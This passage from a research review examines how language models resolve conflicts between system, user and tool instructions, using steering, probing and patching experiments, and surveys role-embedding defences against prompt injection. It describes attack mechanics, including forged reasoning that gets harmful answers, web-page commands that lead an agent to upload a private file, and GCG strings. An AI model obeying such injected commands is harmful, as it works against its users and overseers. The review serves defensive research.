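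Steering with a difference of means can fail too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers more accurate, including probe weights and a difference of means, and none worked consistently on held-out questions. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), researchers have documented this gap between reading information from activations and steering with it in several domains.

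### Why averaging may have helped

One explanation is that the four probes share a direction for "the system wins", and each also contains something specific to its own conflict. Suppose each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction and the specific parts are perpendicular to one another. The average of the four probes then has a cosine of about 0.76 with the shared direction, so a push of 5 along the average moves the hidden state by 3.8 along the shared direction, compared with 2.5 for a single probe.

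But the average could also work without a shared direction, because it contains a separate direction for each conflict. The single probes' scores can't rule this out, since they pool all eight arrangements. If a list probe raised compliance to 0.60 on list conflicts and left it at 0.13 on the others, it would score about 0.25 overall, as the actual list probe did.

One could test whether the probes share a direction by averaging the probes for three conflict categories and steering with that average on the fourth. If they do, compliance should still rise. Probes transfer between categories at near-chance accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, so a mixture of category-specific directions is a serious possibility.

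### Zeng's role-blind steering

Zeng started from the observation that Llama-3.1-8B favours a majority's instruction over a minority's much more reliably than it favours a system instruction over a user's. To build the steering vector, Zeng took hidden states from the MLP output of layer 12 at the last prompt token, then subtracted their average for system-user conflicts from their average for majority-minority conflicts. If the hidden states for majority-minority conflicts contained a general signal that the higher-ranked instruction should win, adding this vector might transfer that signal to system-user conflicts. But the vector also contains every other average difference between the two kinds of prompt, including differences in layout.

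In one test, the system instruction required the word "like" at least 10 times in an explanation of linear regression, and the user instruction required it fewer than twice. The model used the word 4 times at α = 2 and 20 times at α = 8, so only the stronger steering satisfied the system instruction. When the two instructions were swapped, the model used the word 339 times at α = 8, violating the system instruction. The vector increased the number of uses in both cases, regardless of which role had asked for more.

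Another test asked for the capital of China. The system instruction required fewer than 5 words, and the user instruction required at least 30. Steering shortened the answer, but the shortest printed answers still had nine words, and the one at α = 10 was ungrammatical. When the user asked for the short answer instead, steering again shortened it. With the original instructions, a random vector of the same norm also shortened the answer at high strengths.

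Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. In the abstract, Zeng suggests that it boosted whichever instruction the model "potentially internally preferred", and that random directions also increased compliance. The word-count test doesn't fit this description well, because the model followed the user's request for a long answer under weak steering but moved away from it under stronger steering.

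The evidence consists of a few examples, some of them badly broken. The answer with 339 uses of "like", for example, is a repetition loop, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues would presumably have excluded. Zeng's results are good evidence that this particular vector doesn't reliably favour the system instruction, but much weaker evidence that it represents instruction following.

### Authority or general instruction following

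Before the work on role conflicts, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for a general signal of instruction-following in four models (*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, 2025, first posted in 2024). They combined five types of simple instruction, such as including or avoiding certain words, with the same 100 tasks, and trained linear probes to predict whether the model would comply. Before the answer began, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on a type of instruction left out of training.

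They then added the probe's direction to the last layer:

| Model | Success without steering | Random direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The gains are small, and the probe's training data included the prompts used to test steering. Heo and colleagues report slightly worse results when they used separate prompts for training and testing. They also found that rewording a prompt shifted its hidden state in a direction closer to this one than simplifying the instruction or choosing a more familiar task did. Their "instruction-following dimension" may therefore partly represent phrasing.

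A direction like this can raise compliance when there is only one instruction, so it doesn't represent the authority of a role. It also fails on new instruction types, so it probably isn't a general compliance signal either. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that a model's representations of tasks are linearly separable but interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one vector could depend on which instructions are present.

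Even if a general signal exists, strengthening it wouldn't necessarily make the model follow the system instruction more often. Suppose the log odds of following the system instruction equal its strength minus the strength of the user instruction, and these strengths are 1 and 3. The model then follows the system instruction 12% of the time. Doubling both strengths changes the log odds from −2 to −4 and lowers that rate to 2%. General amplification should therefore make Llama-3.1-8B follow the user even more often. The rise to 0.530 and the results for lists and greetings count against general amplification as the explanation for the averaged direction.

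However, those results don't prove that the direction represents system authority. The system's rule always came before the user's, so a preference for the first rule would have the same effect. Alternatively, steering might weaken the most recent instruction, whoever gave it.

### Editing the instructions separately

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, a method that changes how strongly each instruction contributes through attention, without finding a direction for authority. A researcher or a program first marks where the system's and user's rules appear. V-Steer then finds attention heads in which the user's rule contributes more than the system's to the first token of the answer. In those heads, it multiplies the stored value vectors, which carry the content that attention passes on, by 3.5 for the system's rule and 0.25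 for the user's. In a head with contributions of 0.2 from the system's rule and 0.6 from the user's, these would become 0.7 and 0.15.

On a benchmark of system-user conflicts, editing the heads that V-Steer selected raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 6.8% to 83.5%. Editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6%, and editing only the heads that V-Steer had rejected gave 5.4%. The choice of heads matters, although editing a random half also produced a large gain.

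The ranking comes from the labels given to V-Steer, so these results don't show that the model represents the system's authority. V-Steer can also reverse a ranking. When it boosted the intern's rule and suppressed the chief executive's, compliance with the chief executive fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

### Controls for the competing explanations

Steering with random directions of the same length measures how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers. This matters for the averaged direction because its best push was large. It had a length of 7, while a hidden state typically lies about 6.4 from its class mean, as estimated from the variance that Sadeghi and Becker measured at a nearby layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models to say "I don't know", random directions increased this response by 1 to 9 percentage points on questions with unstable wrong answers, compared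 with 18 to 44 points for the fitted direction.

A control with random directions is still needed even though the starting rate is low. A disturbance that made the choice between two instructions random would raise compliance on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.132 to about 0.5. Compliance is close to 0 or 1 in several individual arrangements, which is evidence against random choice, but the control would show how much of the rise doesn't depend on the direction used.

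Swapping the two rules tests whether steering favours one output regardless of which instruction asks for it. Prompts with a single instruction, or with compatible instructions, test whether steering changes compliance in general. Putting both rules in one user message tests whether steering favours the first rule even without a system message. Testing on rules that were not used to fit the direction shows whether it works beyond the conflicts in the training data.

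| Control for steering | Heo and colleagues | Zeng, 2025 | Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues, 2026 (V-Steer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random change | Directions | Direction, few prompts | Not reported | Attention heads |
| Swapped rules or target | No conflicts | Rules, few prompts | Rules | Target, in social conflicts |
| No conflict | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Both rules in one user message | No conflicts | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, in social conflicts |
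| New types of rule | For the probe only | Not reported | Not reported | No fitted direction |
| Broken text | Quality ratings | Printed examples | Intact-answer filter | Repetition rate |

When instructions did not conflict, V-Steer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score only from 55.6 to 53.6, but scores on two safety tasks fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points. An edit that only resolved conflicts between instructions would have left all these scores unchanged.

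The most useful missing control for the averaged direction is probably to steer on prompts that put both rules in a single user message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues already have these prompts, since they used them to calculate the System Authority Delta. If steering made the model follow the first rule in these prompts as often as it follows the system's rule in a conflict between system and user messages, the effect would depend on order and not on authority. If steering had no effect on these prompts, the direction would depend on either the separation between messages or their roles, and testing conflicts between two user messages could help show which.

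## Intervening on the role a text is taken to have

The steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B changed which instruction the model followed, but nobody measured which role the model took either instruction to have. According to the role confusion hypothesis, a model obeys a command on a web page because it mistakes the command for user text. If so, changing the role the model internally assigns to the command should change its behaviour, even if the prompt stays the same. Rewording an attack can't test this, because it changes the style and the role score together.

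Ye and colleagues published their role-confusion paper at ICML 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The two experiments that tried to test its causal claim by intervening on gpt-oss-20b were posted on the forum LessWrong, on 29 June and 20 August 2026, without peer review. Steering had no clear effect on behaviour in the first experiment and a very large effect in the second.

### Steering along the reasoning direction

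The June post, Mogford's replication, used 16 harmful questions, each with a forged justification written either in the style of the model's reasoning or in ordinary prose. The forgeries in reasoning style succeeded on 75% of the questions and the plain ones on 25%. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Mogford checked 20 of its judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

Mogford then steered along the role probe's reasoning direction, both at the point inside a layer where the probe reads and in the hidden state passed on to later layers. This changed CoTness a great deal but didn't change how often forgeries succeeded. When steering brought CoTness to about 0.93, plain forgeries still succeeded 25% of the time and reasoning-style forgeries 75%. Steering along the user direction also changed CoTness without changing behaviour, and steering with a random vector changed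 neither. Very strong steering in both directions made the text incoherent, which looks more like damage than a change of role.

This seemed to show that CoTness accompanies whatever makes the model comply but does not itself cause compliance. Mogford compared the probe to a thermometer, which can identify a sick patient even though cooling the thermometer would not cure the patient.

### The positive control

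A null result is informative only if the setup could have detected an effect. A positive control checks this with a change that should work. For this control, Mogford took the difference between the hidden states of forgeries that had succeeded and those the model had refused, then steered along that direction in the same way.

| Forgeries | Direction of the push | Success before | Success after |
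|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Towards compliance | 25% | 19% |
| Reasoning style | Towards refusal | 75% | 62% |

With 16 questions, the first change amounts to one answer and the second to two, and the first was opposite to the expected direction. The overall correlation between success and the position of the hidden states along this direction was about 0.04, so Mogford withdrew the conclusion about CoTness. The success rate may have stayed flat because the reasoning direction doesn't affect compliance, or because this kind of steering was too weak to affect compliance along any direction.

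The failed control doesn't prove the setup was powerless either. Most successful forgeries were in reasoning style and most refused ones were plain, so the "compliance" direction may largely have captured style. A direction can separate successes from refusals without affecting which one occurs, and the control was meant to resolve this same problem.

The sample was also small, at 16 questions. Even if every change went in the same direction, at least six answers would have to change for a paired comparison to reach significance at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of 30 percentage points.

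Steering does change compliance in gpt-oss-20b under other conditions, as Russinovich (2026) found in *CounterSteer*, a preprint on commands hidden in tool output. For each model, Russinovich subtracted the average hidden state for commands that the model resisted from the average for commands that it followed, after removing differences due to the particular sample and the action requested. To pass a test on held-out attacks, a direction had to lower attack success when subtracted and raise it when added, and the model had to keep acting normally in both cases.

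Adding the direction raised attack success by 11 to 22 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b, the model Mogford used, so steering can affect that model. The attacks, layers and training examples differed from Mogford's, and any of these differences could explain why Mogford's control failed.

In the same procedure, a direction that Russinovich calls "prohibition" separated held-out attacks cleanly, but steering along it left attack success almost unchanged, at 29.9% against 30.3%. This null result is more informative because other directions worked under the same procedure, which makes it less likely that the steering method was too weak. The model probably doesn't use that direction to decide whether to follow the command.

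### Patching and the specificity control

Mogford next tried a stronger intervention, which did change behaviour. The two versions of each prompt were identical up to the forgery, so Mogford could replace the hidden states over a reasoning-style forgery with those from its plain version. Replacing them at layers 8, 12 and 16 lowered the success rate from 75% to 25%, and the answers remained coherent.

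However, replacing the whole passage also replaces everything else that differs between the two phrasings. Attributing the fall to role requires a specificity control, which checks that an unrelated change of the same size has less effect. The patch failed this check, because random changes as large as the full replacement suppressed the attack just as much.

Mogford also tried to isolate the role component, using the four-dimensional subspace in which the probe distinguishes its roles. Replacing only the part of the hidden state in this subspace made too small a change, and replacing the rest made too large a change. Mogford therefore amplified the role part and compared it with an equally amplified part from a random four-dimensional subspace. The difference was not significant (p = 0.6).

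About 95% of the difference between reasoning-style and plain forgeries lay outside the role axes. Mogford takes this, along with the probe's loss of predictive power within a single style, as a hint that role is not the cause. But a component's size is a poor guide to its influence. Hidden states also represent wording, so most of the difference should lie outside the role axes whether or not role is the cause.

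The remaining 5% is also more than expected by chance. A hidden state in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 entries, so a random four-dimensional subspace would contain about 0.14% of the squared length of an unrelated difference vector. If Mogford's percentage refers to squared length, the role subspace contains about 36 times as much.

On the same assumption, the role part is about √0.05 ≈ 0.22 times as long as the full difference. Amplifying it to the full length multiplies it by about 4.5 and pushes the hidden state far beyond the values that either version of the text produces. A strong effect at that size would have been hard to interpret even if the random subspace had had no effect.

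Mogford used patches to try to stop a successful attack, which many kinds of disturbance can do. Making a failed attack succeed is harder to do by accident, particularly when success requires several correct actions. *Readable Before Actionable*, a preprint from October 2026, did this with attacks from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. Copying the hidden state from just before the agent's action in a hijacked run into a run that had resisted the attack raised the attack success rate to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random direction and 7.5% for patching a different position.

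That patch passed its specificity controls, but it copied everything that distinguished the hijacked run, including the action the model was about to take. The controls therefore show that the content of the copied state matters, but they don't establish that its representation of role does.

### What the probe's authors say about its directions

charlescye told Mogford that the null result matched what the role-probe team had found, since he regards the probe's directions as "downstream measurements" of the role feature. He added that the team's early steering experiments had looked good but proved not to be robust, and that they hadn't tested much further.

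Steering along a probe's direction always changes the probe's output, even if the model uses a different part of the hidden state. If the model's behaviour stays the same, we can directly conclude only that this direction doesn't control it at this strength and place.

### Turning tool text into user text

The August post reports a project from the July 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge-Boston Alignment Initiative. The team looked for a direction by a different method and applied it to a different role. They used the agent task from Ye and colleagues, in which gpt-oss-20b summarises a Wikipedia page containing a command to upload a private file.

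The team made two versions of the page, both with the same command. A plain-text label before the command marked it as written by the user in one version and as coming from a tool in the other. The labels imitated the role tags of other models, so they were ordinary text to gpt-oss-20b.

The team recorded the hidden states over the command's tokens at layer 11 and subtracted the average for the tool version from the average for the user version. They scaled this difference relative to the length of the model's hidden states and added it to the same tokens at the same layer while the model read the page. They then used a separate role probe at layer 14 to check whether the role reading had changed. Adding the difference at less than half the length of the hidden state raised Userness to nearly 1, and subtracting it did the same for Toolness.

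The interventions also changed the model's behaviour. Attack success on the tool-labelled command rose steadily from nearly 0 to nearly 80% as the push towards user text grew stronger. The reverse push brought success down to nearly 0. With 50 trials at each strength, a measured rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%, if the trials are independent.

As a specificity control, the team also steered with a random vector, in 20 trials per strength. This sample is small but large enough to detect a difference of this size. For example, if a random vector never succeeded in 20 trials, its true success rate would probably be below 17%.

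The two opposite effects are further evidence that the intervention is specific. Damaging the model might stop it from carrying out a command, but would rarely make it find a file and upload it. Russinovich similarly reports that matched random directions did not raise attack success in any control he measured.

The CAMBRIA result is the most direct evidence so far that role confusion in gpt-oss-20b can cause prompt injection. The label still attributed the command to a tool, but the model obeyed once the command's hidden states became more like those of user-labelled text. A label can therefore affect behaviour through the command's hidden states.

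But the vector contains everything that differed on average between the two versions, so it may include more than the claimed source. As with the frames in the original agent experiment, the user label may also have made the command more prominent. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a vector can shift outputs as intended without revealing what the direction does in the model's computation.

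The vector may also be specific to the command and labels that produced it. Testing it on new commands with labels in a different format would show whether it represents something more general.

### Why the two posts disagree

| | Mogford | CAMBRIA project |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Reasoning | User against tool output |
| Attack | Forged reasoning with a harmful request | Command in a web page |
| Source of the direction | Weights of the role probe | Difference of means between two labels |
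| Sample | 16 questions, two forgeries each | 50 trials per strength |
| Random vectors | No effect on score or success | 20 trials per strength |
| Effect on the role score | Large | Large |
| Effect on attack success | None detected | Nearly 0 to nearly 80%; reverse push to nearly 0 |

The results are compatible because the experiments differ in almost every respect. The CAMBRIA team attribute the earlier failure partly to the probe's weights, which are fitted for prediction rather than for changing behaviour. They also doubt that one axis can capture something as varied as writing style. Their method isolates the effect of a role label, and they expect it to have little effect on reasoning, where the role score depends far more on style.

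Russinovich steered gpt-oss-20b along an axis from a role probe that separated user text from tool text, and this alone changed attack success. He doesn't give the size of the effect, but it shows that a probe's direction can be useful for steering. It also suggests that the choice of role or attack matters at least as much as the use of probe weights. The obvious missing experiment is to steer towards the reasoning role with a difference of means, using many more than 16 questions.

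Selective reporting could also distort the evidence. A commenter on the August post, apparently one of the role-probe authors, says that five people had emailed to report that steering didn't work, and that in retrospect all five had tested only forged reasoning. Those unpublished failures make Mogford's result look less like an accident of one setup. They aren't evidence against the user-tool result, because none of the five had tried to produce it.

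### A model on which the role axis fails

Russinovich repeated the user-tool test on Qwen3-30B and found that steering along the role axis did not change attack success. Adding the direction fitted to commands the model had followed or resisted, at a matched strength, raised attack success by 14 percentage points. This result gave the experiment the positive control that Mogford's lacked.

The role scores showed the same difference between the models. Successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers tested, but Userness didn't predict success on Qwen3-30B. In 96% of the gpt-oss-20b samples, however, the injected command looked more like tool text than the legitimate record beside it did. An attack may therefore need only a relative rise in Userness, not one large enough for the probe to classify the command as user text.

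Russinovich concludes that role is a model-specific correlate of following injected commands, and that intervening on it does not work in every model. Two models are too few to say which case is more common. Whether Qwen3-30B follows a command may also depend on a role feature that this probe failed to find.

Even an edit along a correct role direction might have no effect on some attacks. Russinovich separately tested attacks that keep the agent's legitimate tool call but change one of its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Probes on the injected text were near chance at predicting whether these attacks would succeed (AUROC 0.527), while probes at the point where the model wrote the argument reached 0.824 to 0.903. In a typical successful attack, the model quoted the injected sentence in its own reasoning and then adopted it. An edit confined to the web page's tokens doesn't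 directly change those later tokens.

### Separating role from everything else

Patching can replace the role component alone or everything except that component. Suppose a recipient prompt has hidden state h, a donor prompt has hidden state h_D, and d is a role direction of length 1. The two patches are:

role only: h + [d · (h_D − h)] d

everything else: h_D − [d · (h_D − h)] d

For example, let d = (1, 0), h = (−2, 1) and h_D = (1, 5). The role-only patch gives (1, 1), which takes the donor's first entry and keeps the recipient's second. The other patch gives (−2, 5). Both patches use only values that the two prompts produced, so neither needs amplification.

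*Readable Before Actionable* applied these patches to Qwen-2.5-7B, using 100 pairs of prompts. At layers 18 to 22, the role-only patch changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while patching everything else changed it in 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16, neither patch changed it in any pair.

These figures are weaker evidence for role than they appear, because the pairs weren't designed to test it. In each pair, one user asked about the weather and the other asked for a calculation, and both requests were genuine. Changing whether text counts as an instruction shouldn't turn a calculation into a weather report. The "role" direction evidently carried information about which tool the user wanted, so "role" may be the wrong name for it at those layers. The preprint acknowledges that this experiment tests sensitivity along the direction and doesn't use a pair that differs only in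 role.

The same method of finding a role direction did badly on realistic attacks. The table shows success rates for attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks after the researchers reduced the hidden state's projection onto each direction:

| Direction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Role | Near the baseline | 31.6% |
| Random | Near the baseline | 32.1% |
| Hijacked minus resisted runs | 21.2% | 19.5% |

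The last row is a positive control, so the failure of the role direction is informative. However, the role direction was derived from user messages in which a command was either a request or material for another task. It therefore distinguishes instructions from data within one role and might have little to do with the difference between user and tool tags.

### An experiment that could decide the question

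A decisive experiment would combine the agent task from the CAMBRIA project with the two patches above. Researchers would first estimate the role direction as the difference between mean activations on neutral passages inside real user tags and inside real tool tags. These passages would contain no commands or claims about their source, so the direction couldn't encode the wording of an attack or the appearance of a particular label.

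They would then take pairs of pages that contain the same command, under a user label in one and a tool label in the other. The two labels would have the same number of tokens so that the command's positions match. They would patch the command's hidden states from the user-labelled page into the tool-labelled page in three ways, replacing the whole state, only the role component, or everything except the role component. They would also patch in the opposite direction.

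The complete patch is the positive control. If it doesn't raise attack success, the other two results mean little. If it does, and role confusion is the cause, the role-only patch should reproduce most of the rise and the patch of everything else should produce little. If the cause is prominence or some other property of the label, the pattern should reverse. An even split would suggest either several causes or a role direction that captures only part of the model's role feature.

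Researchers should compare the role-only patch with changes of the same length along a few dozen random directions, not just one. Applying the role change to other sentences on the page would test whether the effect depends on changing the command itself. Researchers should also count incoherent answers and check that the agent still completes its ordinary task.

Later layers can undo a patch by reconstructing the original role from the surrounding page, and a null result would then show only that the patch did not last. Measuring Userness at every later layer would reveal this. *Readable Before Actionable* reports a possible example with its attack-fitted direction on Qwen-2.5-7B. Editing a single position left attack success at 31.3% at layer 20 and 54.2% at layer 24, while editing at both layers 20 and 22 lowered it to 27.1%. Patching the whole command at several layers is therefore safer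 than patching it at one layer.

Attack success alone can't show whether an intervention made the model treat the command as the user's or made it more obedient in general. To help tell these apart, researchers could ask the model to list the user's requests after it has read the page. A change in role should make the model include the command in its list, while a general increase in obedience should raise uploads without changing the list. The model's answers may not match the representation that controls its actions, so this test would supplement the patches, not replace them.

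Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% with 80% probability takes about 60 independent trials per condition, so researchers would need many different commands and pages, not repeated runs on one page. They should estimate the direction on one set of passages, choose the layers on a second set of commands, and report the result on a third. They should include gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, since steering along a role axis has produced different results on these two models.

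## Models given a role signal in every token

The experiments described so far search for an unknown role direction in a trained model. Some designers instead build the role into the model's vectors. The software that assembles a prompt tracks where each token came from, so it can alter the token's vector to indicate its role. Researchers then know the signal exactly, although the model still has to learn how to respond to it.

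A role signal in every token could also make up for the weakness of role tags. In the models that Ye and colleagues tested, writing style largely overrides the tags. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that tags occupy only a few tokens, so their effect probably fades over a long text. An attacker who controls only the text can't remove a signal that is in every token.

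### A learned vector for each role

Before the first layer, a model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a second vector for the token's role:

x = e + s(role)

For example, if a word has the embedding (3, 1) and the data role has the vector (0.5, −1), the word enters the first layer as their sum, (3.5, 0). Wu and colleagues use four such vectors, one each for system text, user text, third-party data and the model's own output. Training adjusts these vectors together with the rest of the model.

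Wu and colleagues tested ISE on Llama-2-13B by hiding commands in the input data that told the model to print the word "hacked". With no attacks in the training data, the model avoided the word 50.6% of the time with special delimiter tokens and 66.4% with ISE. With attacks in the training data, the rates were 99.2% with delimiters alone and 99.8% with ISE. On new variations of the attacks, ISE raised the rate from 82.9% to 90.3%. Its scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, stayed within two points of the delimiter model's. All these tests used single exchanges, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

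This approach is also called role embeddings. In early experiments on Llama 3, researchers used the model's existing embeddings of the words "user" and "assistant" as the role vectors. They wanted to weaken many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user's message contains a long series of fake exchanges where the assistant misbehaves. Fine-tuning with the role vectors weakened these attacks more than the same fine-tuning without them. Adding the vectors at nearly every layer worked better than adding them only at the input, but it also made the model worse at continuing number sequences.

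### A fixed rotation for data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, leave the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotate those of data. They split each embedding into pairs of entries and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

A word with the embedding (3, 1) has that embedding in an instruction, but in data the embedding is rotated 90 degrees to (−1, 3). The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what it means.

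ISE shifts every data token by the same vector, whereas a rotation's shift depends on the token. A 90-degree rotation moves (3, 1) to (−1, 3), a shift of (−4, 2), but it moves (1, −2) to (2, 1), a shift of (1, 3). A linear probe therefore can't always detect a rotation. If the only two words were (3, 1) and (−3, −1), their data versions would be (−1, 3) and (1, −3), and no straight line could separate the instructions from the data. Linear probes do separate the two versions in practice, so real embeddings are evidently less symmetrical.

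Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instructions and answers that included no attacks. They compared ASIDE with ISE and with a standard architecture whose prompt stated which parts were data and marked them with special tokens. One of their benchmarks, SEP, puts an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. Its separation score is the share of these instructions that the model ignores in the data, among those it follows when they appear among the real instructions. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the standard architecture. Ordinary ability changed little, except that Mistral 7B dropped on one of two measures.

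ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of hidden commands, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. ISE barely helped on either. On Llama-2-13B, attacks like those from Wu and colleagues succeeded 44.2% of the time with ISE and 45.3% without it. Wu and colleagues had found a larger drop on the same base model, from about 49% to 34%. The two teams used different training data and baselines, so the benefit of ISE may depend on these details.

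### Whether the signal survives to later layers

To see how many layers the signal lasts, Zverev and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. They chose prompts in which individual words weren't enough to tell the two apart. In the standard model, the probes became reliable only after several layers. With ISE and ASIDE, they were 100% accurate on the input embeddings. ISE's accuracy then fell to about the standard model's level in later layers, while ASIDE's remained the highest.

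Later layers can overwrite or subtract a vector added at the input, and the training examples here contained no attacks that would have made the vector especially useful. It is less clear why the rotation lasts longer. It may change each token differently, so that later layers can't cancel it by subtracting one constant vector.

A lasting role signal doesn't guarantee that a model will resist attacks. On the same Llama-3.1-8B model, ASIDE reduced attack success from 13.6% to 4.1% on one benchmark but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on another, even though the probes show that the role information is still available.

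Zverev and colleagues also fitted a direction at layer 15 to separate instructions from other text. In the standard model, 39% of the tokens in commands planted in data scored positively on it, compared with 15% in ASIDE. The comparison favours ASIDE because the non-instruction examples used to fit its direction had rotated embeddings, so the direction could have learned to detect the rotation itself. In that case, a low score would show that the rotation is still detectable, but not necessarily that the model interprets the command differently.

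### Removing the signal

The most direct test of the rotation is to remove it without retraining. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 SEP examples with an instruction planted in the data and gave only that instruction unrotated embeddings. The model followed it almost twice as often as it did with rotated embeddings. The weights and words were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the embeddings.

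This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison between two separately trained models. It also avoids a problem with the user-tool steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b, whose vector contained everything that differed on average between two labelled pages. Here the researchers changed only the signal they had built in. But the model had never seen a few unrotated words in the middle of rotated data during training, and the mismatch might have drawn attention to the command. Testing whether the model stops following a genuine instruction when it is rotated would help rule this out.

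### A signal at every layer

If a signal fades after the input, one remedy is to add it again at each layer. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, do this with a separate set of learned role vectors for each layer:

h′(token, layer) = h(token, layer) + s(role, layer)

The role signal distinguishes three roles: instructions from the system or user, data, and the model's response. It adds about 0.4 million parameters to the 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

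Simple hidden commands almost never worked after training on attacks, whichever signal the model had. Kariyappa and Suh therefore used a stronger attack, GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes it obey. These are the attack success rates:

| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
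| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Supervised training shows the model good answers, while preference training shows it a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Using vectors at every layer worked best in all six comparisons, beating the next best method by a factor of 1.4 to 9.3. The paper gives a range of 1.6 to 9.2, which leaves out the smallest improvement, in the last row. The models mostly kept their general ability, though Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 4.2% after supervised training.

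The result fits the idea that a signal added only at the input fades, but it doesn't show that fading is the reason. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new design also has 33 times as many role vectors as ISE would need for the same three roles, so training has more ways to change the model's response. Kariyappa and Suh don't report probing each layer or testing the model with the vectors removed after training.

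### Separating the vector from the training

In the same experiment, GCG succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 99.5% of the time before any training on attacks. Preference training with ordinary delimiters lowered this to 13.0%, and replacing the delimiters with vectors at every layer lowered it by only another 10.2 points. Comparing the final model with the original would therefore attribute to the vectors an improvement that came mostly from training.

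Training can also account for the harm. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on ASIDE, tested that design on gpt-oss-20b in *Heads of Security*. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the ASIDE model scored 71.7% without worked examples in the prompt, and the original model scored 72.0%. With five worked examples, the ASIDE model scored 52.1% and the original 68.3%. These prompts contained only trusted text, so nothing was rotated, and the loss must come from the fine-tuned weights. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data, which consisted of single exchanges, was too narrow. The ASIDE model also completed only 10% of ordinary tasks in AgentDojo because it struggled to produce usable tool calls.

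Their own method freezes the model's weights and uses the role to adjust attention. Each attention head learns how much to reduce its attention to text from each source. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a web page. If it multiplies the page's share by 0.1 and rescales the total to 1, the request gets 0.91 and the page 0.09. In a test with commands from an attacker model trained to find weaknesses, the method lowered the attacks' highest success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 97% to 10%. With five worked examples, the MMLU-Pro score was 67.2%, close to the original model's.

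Vectors alone can also work on a frozen model. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, trained one vector for each layer of Qwen3.5-9B after the first and added them only to untrusted text. For comparison, Penman retrained the model on the same examples using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights. The table shows SEP results, where utility is the share of trusted instructions that the model follows, and the success of attacks on access-control prompts from TensorTrust:

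| Method | Separation | Utility | TensorTrust attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Vectors, model frozen | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Retraining, no role signal | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Retraining, special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |

The third row shows that separation scores can be misleading on their own. A model with no added role signal reached almost the same separation as the frozen model with vectors, partly because it had also stopped following many of the trusted extra instructions. The separation score excludes those cases, so the problem appears only in the utility score.

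The second row is good evidence that vectors can change how a model treats a passage without any change to its weights. The SEP score probably overstates their effect, because the training examples resembled that benchmark, but they did not resemble the TensorTrust attacks. The model could also still read the passages with the vectors added. It correctly answered 75% of questions about passages that contained attacks, compared with 68% without the vectors.

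However, Penman trained the vectors to make the model ignore instructions in the marked text, so they might represent a command such as "don't obey this" rather than the fact that the text came from a tool. Such vectors show that the model can respond to a signal in that position, but not which role feature, if any, the model already had.

### Testing a probe against a known signal

A built-in signal also lets researchers check the methods they use to find unknown signals. If they give an ISE model the same passages once as user text and once as data, the difference of means at the input is exactly the data vector minus the user vector, whatever the passages contain.

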